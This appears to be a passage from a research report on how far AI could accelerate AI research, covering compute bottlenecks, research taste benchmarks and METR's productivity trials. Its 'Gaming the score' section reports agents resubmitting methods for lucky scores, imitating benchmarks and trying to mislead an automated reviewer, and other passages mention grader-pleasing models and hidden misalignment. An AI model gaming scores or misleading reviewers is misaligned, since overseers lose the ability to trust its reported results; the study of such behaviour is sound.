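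Both models start from the same history, in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. When an input gets cheaper and still takes up more of the budget, buyers must be substituting it for labour, so the baseline model finds a high elasticity. But the largest models grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation cost less. When an input gets more expensive and buyers spend a larger share on it anyway, they probably can't easily replace it with labour, so the second model finds a low elasticity.

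To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need data on companies that got cheaper compute without training bigger models, or that trained bigger models without getting cheaper compute. The four companies all expanded over the same decade, so there is little such variation.

A more basic problem is that companies rarely publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. With a fixed ratio, the number of frontier-scale experiments can change only through x, so the second model estimates the importance of an input that was assumed to be constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

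One argument they mention against the baseline model is that adding training compute to the regression changes the estimate enormously, which should not happen if the model is right. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, so the added variable was already part of the outcome. Adding it could change the estimate even if the baseline model were correct, which weakens the argument. This overlap also makes the second model's closer fit unsurprising.

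In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. Some forecasts assume the strictest case. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion and means that a slowdown in compute slows the growth of time horizons in proportion.

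### How researchers could get more out of the same chips

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) is the most detailed reply to the bottleneck argument, though he describes it as a rough research note. He reports that economists' estimates for other industries imply elasticities of roughly 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, progress could then become at most 2 to 100 times as fast. The elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing gives a maximum of about 5 times.

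Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

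Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if testing a new way of working requires experiments.

His more important argument is that research needs experiments, not compute as such, and that researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate the results. They could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and write more efficient code. Each of these raises E in the formula. If each experiment needs a tenth of the compute, a ceiling of 5 rises to 50.

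Some of these gains would run out. For example, researchers can stop an experiment only so early and still learn something from it.

But one source of savings might continue for as long as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability and run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L and E then both grow in proportion to A, and so does R, whatever the elasticity. As when labour was the only input, acceleration sustains itself if λ/β is above 1. On this view, the elasticity matters much less, because neither input stays fixed.

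The argument works only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain informative. If researchers must always test ideas on near-frontier models, better algorithms don't help, because, as Whitfill and Wu note, these algorithms improve experiments and final training runs equally and leave the ratio between them unchanged. More frontier-scale experiments would then require a higher x, which means better extrapolation from small tests. A fixed x has no effect on whether growth explodes, but Davidson in effect expects automated researchers to keep raising it.

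Davidson also argues from history. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible frontier-scale experiments has fallen a lot over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because some of the measured progress came from algorithms that help more as training runs grow.

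Finally, Davidson finds low ceilings on the speed-up implausible in themselves. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make today's progress six times as fast. Based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, he considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Because he derives this elasticity from a judgement about the greatest possible speed-up, it can't independently support that judgement. Davidson suggests that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling and defend it.

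He thinks that within this range, compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. But under the formula, a thousand times the labour makes progress only about 10 times as fast at the bottom of his range and 32 times as fast at the top. The early stages could still be dramatic, but the threefold difference between those speeds is not negligible.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the compute bottleneck. He defines an explosion as an increase in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year, without more hardware. At the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year, five orders of magnitude would take about five years. Ho later estimated the chance of a similar event at about 15%. AGI could arrive noticeably sooner with a much smaller increase, so these figures are not estimates of the chance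 that automation shortens the path.

### The one-person laboratory

In forum comments on Davidson's note, a critic objected that laboratories at any earlier stage could have used the same reasoning and would have been wrong. He imagined a laboratory with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. Bob could apply the formula with a low elasticity and conclude that even billions of superintelligences would make his research only a few times as fast. Yet real laboratories, with only human staff, are far more than a few times as fast as Bob.

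Bob's conclusion does not follow from the formula. Suppose that a real laboratory has 1,000 researchers, so that Bob provides a ten-thousandth of its labour, and that the elasticity is 0.7. If labour and compute have equal weight in the real laboratory, Bob's progress is about 2,000 times slower than the laboratory's, and unlimited labour could make his progress about 10,000 times as fast. Bob wrongly gives the two inputs equal weight in his own laboratory, where so many chips are idle that labour's share would be about 98%.

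Low ceilings on the gains from extra labour thus depend on both labour and compute being scarce at today's laboratories. That seems roughly right, since companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers ask for more chips. But it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped being useful just above the amount that companies now employ.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that anyone who expects a company with fewer researchers and less time, but the same total compute, to make much less progress should also expect a large number of automated researchers to make much more. The formula supports this only in part. At an elasticity of 0.7, making staff ten times slower cuts the pace of progress by a factor of 4.2, while making them ten times faster raises it by a factor of only 2.4. At an elasticity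 of 1, both factors are 3.2. The loss from slower staff can be larger than the gain from faster staff, but for the loss to be large and the gain zero, the curve relating research labour to progress would have to bend very sharply exactly where laboratories are now.

History provides a better test than thought experiments about imaginary companies. Since AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current era of image recognition, the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.7 and the two were equally important today, labour's share in 2012 would have been about 2%, so doubling the number of researchers would have made almost no difference. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became abundant. Neither seems true, so a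 low elasticity between labour and raw compute is hard to defend.

The view that limited compute would hold back progress is easier to defend if frontier-scale experiments are the input. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), the forum copy of Greenblatt and Lifland's essay, argued that the number of such experiments has not grown since 2012, so the historical test doesn't apply to them. The commenter added that if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, extra compute might well have stopped helping. In the earlier exchange, Davidson also found the historical argument compelling against the simple model but less powerful against this one.

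The statistics and the thought experiments therefore both leave open how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones.

### How companies divide their chips

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their research costs.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
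|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder includes compute for generating synthetic training data and for training models that the companies never released, as well as for experiments. The estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, without which it would be about 12%. It is unclear from these three companies whether companies behind the frontier run fewer experiments, as one might expect given that they can copy what works.

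The split shows that a laboratory could gain little by reallocating its chips within research. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for the rest of its research. Taking chips away from customers would free up more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided about evenly between research and serving users. Moving all of it to research would double research compute and, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, make progress about 1.4 times as fast, but the company would lose its product revenue. Buying chips has added much more compute, with OpenAI's total growing about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

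Laboratories may have more room to improve how they use the chips they already have. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during research than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments. AI agents that work around the clock could reduce this idle time. But automated researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the best division of chips between these uses to future research.

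### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

Better data on past spending would help, but price changes are indirect evidence of what researchers could do with less compute. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each makes. They would also test how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. This second test would directly address the dispute over frontier-scale experiments, but it takes enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

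Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying managers about the gains from doubling researchers, compute or both. In principle, the answers would be enough to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. At an elasticity of 1, the gain from doubling both equals the product of the two separate gains. Doubling both gives more than that product if labour and compute are poor substitutes, and less if they are good ones.

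Doubling is too small a change, however. The table shows what the formula predicts with equal weights.

| Elasticity (σ) | Product of the separate gains from doubling | Gain from doubling both | Product of the separate gains from a tenfold increase | Gain from a tenfold increase in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.94 | 2 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

With a doubling, the results predicted by elasticities of 0.8 and 1 differ by only 3%, too little for any survey of managers to detect, even though an elasticity of 0.8 implies a ceiling of 16 and an elasticity of 1 implies none. With a tenfold change, the difference is 28%. The AI Futures Project asked researchers about a tenfold cut in compute, which is a large enough change, but its question varied only one of the two inputs.

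A laboratory could more easily give a team ten times as much AI labour for a trial than ten times as many people. Whitfill and Wu announced in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such trials among the data they wanted from AI companies.

The closest published measurement may be the "expenditure horizon" that METR (2026) applied to NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. It compares what people and AI agents achieve at different levels of total spending on labour and experiment compute. Because it combines the two costs, it measures the return on the whole research budget, not how far one input can replace the other. To estimate this elasticity of substitution, METR would have to repeat the test with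 separate limits on labour and compute. Even then, tests on such a small model would not show whether the results hold for frontier models.

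## Research taste, and training it when feedback is slow and hard to check

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging what their results mean. It matters more as coding gets faster. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and five of the ideas it tests work. If AI agents start writing the code ten times faster, more experiments will be ready to run, but the laboratory can still run only 100, so it still finds five improvements a month. Someone who could pick experiments well enough that ten of the 100 worked would double the output. Anthropic reports that in its own work, running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, so the question becomes which experiments are worth running.

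In the formula for research effort, better taste has the same effect as more experiment compute, because researchers learn more from each experiment. With labour's share at 0.4 and an elasticity of 1, doubling taste makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If labour and compute are poor substitutes and AI labour is plentiful, research runs close to a ceiling proportional to experiment compute, so doubling taste nearly doubles the pace. Better taste therefore speeds up research most if the sceptics are right that compute is the bottleneck. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for an explosion driven by taste alone. But if AI lacks taste, the people who have it become the bottleneck, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that extra computing power for AI researchers then adds less and less.

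### Taste measured in chip-hours

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured taste by how much experiment compute it saves. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, so a model can't do well just by coding well. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

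Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2, meaning it took half the time on the same chip. This doesn't imply that the model could do the work in the same time with half as many chips, because running experiments one after another allows more rounds of learning.

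Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' shows no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can hold if scores rise quickly at first and then flatten out, because a model can then reach the expert's level much sooner and still finish only slightly ahead. Final quality matters more to a laboratory that wants results nobody has achieved before.

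The tasks also come with a clean score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores. The transcripts point to a more specific weakness, which is that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run and so had no good way to tell real gains from chance. The best experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores vary between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that.

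Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI grader sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. A well-defined task with a budget of forty chip-hours may not require invention, so this result gives little evidence about whether AI could invent something like the transformer.

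### The cost of feedback

AI companies have improved coding models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the higher scores. This suits programming because tests can run in seconds and clearly pass or fail. A research idea may need days of training runs before anyone knows whether it works.

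The table compares the cost of 100,000 scored attempts, assuming $2.50 per GPU-hour (the price Jaffe and Sherburn use), one GPU for each coding task and no idle time. The costs exclude the computation the model needs to generate its answers. The last column assumes that all attempts can run in parallel.

| Each attempt | GPU-hours for 100,000 | Cost | Time on 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute coding task, one GPU | 1,700 | $4,200 | 12.5 minutes |
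| Half-hour training run, one GPU | 50,000 | $125,000 | 6 hours |
| Eight-hour experiment, eight GPUs | 6.4 million | $16 million | 33 days |
| One-week experiment, 1,000 GPUs | 16.8 billion | $42 billion | 240 years |

The eight-hour experiments cost 3,840 times as much as the coding tasks. Still, $16 million is affordable for a company like OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The cost becomes prohibitive only for much larger experiments, like those in the last row.

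Spending more money doesn't remove the wait, though, because reinforcement learning goes in rounds, and the model has to learn from one batch of scores before its next attempts can improve. With 1,000 rounds of 100 attempts, one-minute tasks take at least 17 hours and eight-hour experiments at least 11 months, however many chips the company owns. If it takes three months to tell whether a research direction is good, 1,000 rounds take 250 years.

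Research results are also noisy. Suppose one idea is better than another by half the standard deviation between identical runs. If a laboratory tests each idea once, the better one scores higher only 64% of the time. Picking the better one 95% of the time takes about 22 runs of each, which would raise the $16 million cost to about $350 million. Training can still work if some comparisons are wrong, because random errors average out, but it needs more attempts.

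Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If an idea helps small models but not large ones, results from small models will favor it every time, and the AI will learn to prefer ideas of that kind. An experiment may also fail because of a bug rather than the idea, which is one reason Jaffe and Sherburn kept the coding agent fixed. No program can score whether an idea is new or important, and people often disagree about that for years.

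### Automatic scores and small experiments

The simplest remedy is to train on the parts of research that a computer can score. For example, a faster kernel has to produce the same output as the old one in less time, and a program can check both. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic presents this as a test, but the same score could be used as a reward in training.

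A score can also let agents search for solutions to a more open-ended problem. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and built the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

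That last problem affects small experiments in general. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much short, small trials can achieve. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or sycophancy, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and had the result scored on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

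On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so they seem to need several different scores. But a 4.7-fold increase is small compared with the gap between these models and frontier models, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the most valuable algorithms show their full benefit only when scaled up by several orders of magnitude.

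Some frontier research may not need that extrapolation. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, so each trial took little compute even on a large model. A change to the architecture would be much harder to test this way, because the laboratory would have to retrain the large model from scratch.

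### Predicting results before running the experiment

A laboratory could also train a model to predict experimental results, then run only the experiments that look promising or whose outcome is hard to predict. In the opening example, a model that removed 50 of the 100 ideas without losing any good ones would double the improvements per experiment. The laboratory would already have training data, because every experiment it runs pairs a description with a result.

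Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from their earlier runs. They gave models the description of each experiment and the results of the ones before it, and asked them to predict the score. Errors are measured in units of the typical change from one experiment to the next. Always guessing the previous score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation prevents any average below 0.21. The best models have closed about half of that gap. If the trend continues, future models would close 90% of it by October 2030, which is slow compared with the multiplier, which doubles every three months. AI seems to be improving faster at research than at predicting results.

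A predictor could even replace the experiment as the source of reward, so that each attempt takes seconds again, but training might then favour ideas that the predictor overrates. Chen and colleagues suggest the more cautious approach of training forecasters to select which expensive, long-running experiments to try first, and still running the ones they select.

### Grades and records

When research has no measurable result to train on, a company can have another model grade the work against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether an experiment has a proper control. The rubric breaks one vague judgement into several easier ones, and the total score serves as the reward. But if the grader lacks taste, the model being trained will learn the grader's mistakes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two research proposals and found that swapping their order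 changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

AI can produce novel ideas on request, but novelty doesn't show which ideas are good. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let agents use only ideas that an AI judge considered sufficiently novel. The novelty score of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. But in a separate audit, the more novel method did worse than the less novel one. For power seeking, the more novel method did much better.

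Models can also learn from past research, where the experiments have already been run. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. A model can practise on these pairs without running any experiments, but this helps only if the labels are a good measure of taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used the rate at which papers gain citations. Models predicted it badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a poor measure of taste.

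*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with the papers that researchers published after a cut-off date. A mismatch alone doesn't show that a proposal is bad, because an AI might have a good idea that nobody pursued. So experts also rated the unmatched proposals and papers, without knowing which were which. They considered the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The comparison favors the papers, because each describes work that somebody managed to finish.

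Published papers also leave out most failures, and a model trained only on successes can't learn to avoid dead ends. AI companies' internal logs are better because they include abandoned experiments and the reasons people gave for trying them, but they still cover only experiments that someone chose to run.

### Whether taste comes from training on other things

Companies may not need to train taste directly. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the rapid improvement they measured could be a by-product of general gains in capability, in which case direct training might speed it up further. *TASTE* provides evidence against the by-product explanation, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on its test even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

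One report describes direct training of research taste. The startup Inherent used reinforcement learning to improve an agent's choice of experiments, according to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news story. The agent runs on a model with only 27 billion parameters, but it reportedly beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at replicating scientific papers. A replication has a known answer, so this result is weak evidence that such training would help an agent choose among untested ideas.

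### Gaming the score

All these methods reward a score, and agents sometimes find ways to raise it without doing better research. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approves each method. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one lucky resubmission reached the top three for its failure.

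Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the official submissions of the four leading models they tested. They think this is partly because they designed the tasks and instructions to prevent it. Of the invalid submissions they found, a third involved training on data reserved for checking the results.

These low rates come from agents that searched for good methods but did not learn from the scores. Under reinforcement learning, every undetected trick would earn a reward and become more common. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and they expect more trouble from agents that pursue reward more strongly. A company can catch many tricks by comparing results against a hidden benchmark, but in fuzzier research it may not know what to check.

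### Three tests of judgement

*TASTE* is the most direct test of whether AI can tell good research ideas from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Scores from researchers who had not joined the same discussion agreed with that researcher's ranking 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

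With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored only narrowly above chance, and guessing could explain all the other models' scores. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points across the models. Part of the gap therefore comes from following the prompt too closely, which training might fix.

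Models did better in Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step. Its researchers reviewed real sessions in which a colleague worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the colleague had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of the session, compared each model's choice with the human's. It rated Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

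Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it selected moments where the person had chosen badly. Suppose that people take a detour in 100 of every 1,000 decisions, and that AI would do better in 64 of those. If AI would also choose worse in a tenth of the other 900, it would do worse in 90 decisions and be the worse researcher overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, since every model was tested on the same moments.

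Chen and colleagues report the clearest win for AI. They asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours on an idea for fixing one of the failures. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better than the researchers' ideas on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

| Test | What the AI does | What decides | Best result |
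|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | Chooses between two untested proposals | An experienced researcher's preference | 60%, against 77% for researchers |
| Anthropic's research-step test | Suggests the next step in a project | A Claude model that knows the outcome | Better than the person's step in 64% of selected cases |
| Chen and colleagues | Proposes and tests about 150 methods | Benchmark scores | Better than the best human idea on seven of seven failures |

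The results differ mainly because the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could test their ideas. Their result was the best of about 150 scored methods, while people submitted about four ideas per failure and could not revise them. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four is about one. So the agents' best idea would still beat the people's best if the agents' typical idea were a full standard deviation worse. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result.

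Quick tests that need little compute can therefore replace much of the taste that a researcher would otherwise need. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores, which further supports this. But if each trial took a week on 1,000 chips, no laboratory could run 150 of them for every question, and the quality of the first few ideas would matter a great deal. *TASTE* tests the ability to choose before seeing any results, as a researcher would have to do in that situation.

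The tests also measure different skills. Models do well at designing and adjusting experiments once the problem is fixed, but worse at choosing which problem is worth the effort. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split outside AI research in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, which compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

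### Will weak feedback remain a limit?

The argument that research taste will remain a bottleneck starts with errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. Automated research could then look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. Training on human judgement would not remove these errors, because the people grading the work would miss them too, and more attempts would only make the AI better at producing work that looks right.

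This argument is stronger for alignment than for capabilities. If a laboratory chooses a bad training method, its next model will probably do worse than expected on tests, which exposes the mistake. But a model that hides its misalignment might pass every test. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Slow feedback therefore affects the date of AGI mostly by adding cost and delay, and the size of both depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

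Human judgement may also be easier to match than it seems. Before their discussions, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 77% figure comes from cases that Baig and colleagues selected because someone had a strong and confident preference. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 17% came from one person misreading the proposal. AI could reduce both kinds of error without any special talent for research. But low agreement also makes human preferences a poor training signal.

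The opposite view is that people acquire taste from very little feedback, so AI should be able to as well. A researcher who finishes one serious experiment a week sees about 500 results in ten years. People also learn from papers, colleagues and other people's failures, and a model can read far more than any person. If reinforcement learning needs 100,000 attempts, that may be a weakness of the method rather than a requirement for learning taste.

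Today's models don't reliably show this ability. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences, only some of them improved. The models often relied on shortcuts in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

AI has other advantages that might make up for this. A company has to train good taste into a model only once, and every copy then has it. The company can also pool the results of all its agents. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a tenth of OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 would have paid for about three million of the eight-hour, eight-GPU experiments. Since companies run experiments anyway to improve their models, much of the feedback could come at little extra cost. The feedback would still arrive slowly and come mostly from small models.

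Anthropic thinks AI may eventually acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain jokes. It also argues that AI research would speed up even if AI lacked taste. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If AI does nearly all of that work, each human researcher can direct far more of it. But those researchers would still share a limited supply of chips, so the gain would depend on how well they, or the models they consult, choose among many more possible experiments.

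## How much AI speeds up individual researchers and research tasks

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

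Random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, but agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect still matters, because most later estimates depend on what people believe they could do without AI.

### Why METR had to change the trial

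METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten took 18% less time when they could use AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

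Leaving a few such tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial shows no effect. METR thinks the bias in its own results is limited, since most developers and tasks stayed in, but it treats those results as a probable lower bound on the speedup.

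Agents also made it hard to record the time spent on a task, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR has considered several other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but they would be less like real work. METR could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but that would probably drive away even more of the developers keenest to use AI.

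METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that needs no control group. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It then used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These figures cover only the tasks that staff gave to the agent, not the rest of their working day.

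### What counts as a labour speed-up

A labour speed-up has to cover everything researchers do, including meetings, thinking and writing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines it as the value of X at which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have all its technical staff work X times faster at everything. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration" to distinguish it from having X times as many employees, which is worth much less.

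A large gain on some tasks can be a small gain overall. Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast. To make the researcher four times as fast, AI would have to make 83% of the work ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

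This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of the tasks that now take less time. If the researcher still spends 60% of the week on the AI-assisted tasks, they complete ten times as many of them. The size of the speedup therefore depends on whether it is measured on the original mix of work or on the AI-assisted tasks alone.

| Question | Answer |
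|---|---|
| How much faster does AI make the work the researcher used to do? | 2.2 times |
| How much more valuable is the researcher's output, if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1? | 4 times |
| How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | 6.4 times |

The middle row is the closest to Greenblatt's test. The last row overstates the gain because it counts extra tasks at the full time a person would have needed, even if nobody would have spent that time on them. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

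### What researchers report

Surveys of technical staff show the same difference between speed and value. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers about both. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical. They recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, though the trial studied different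 people doing different work.

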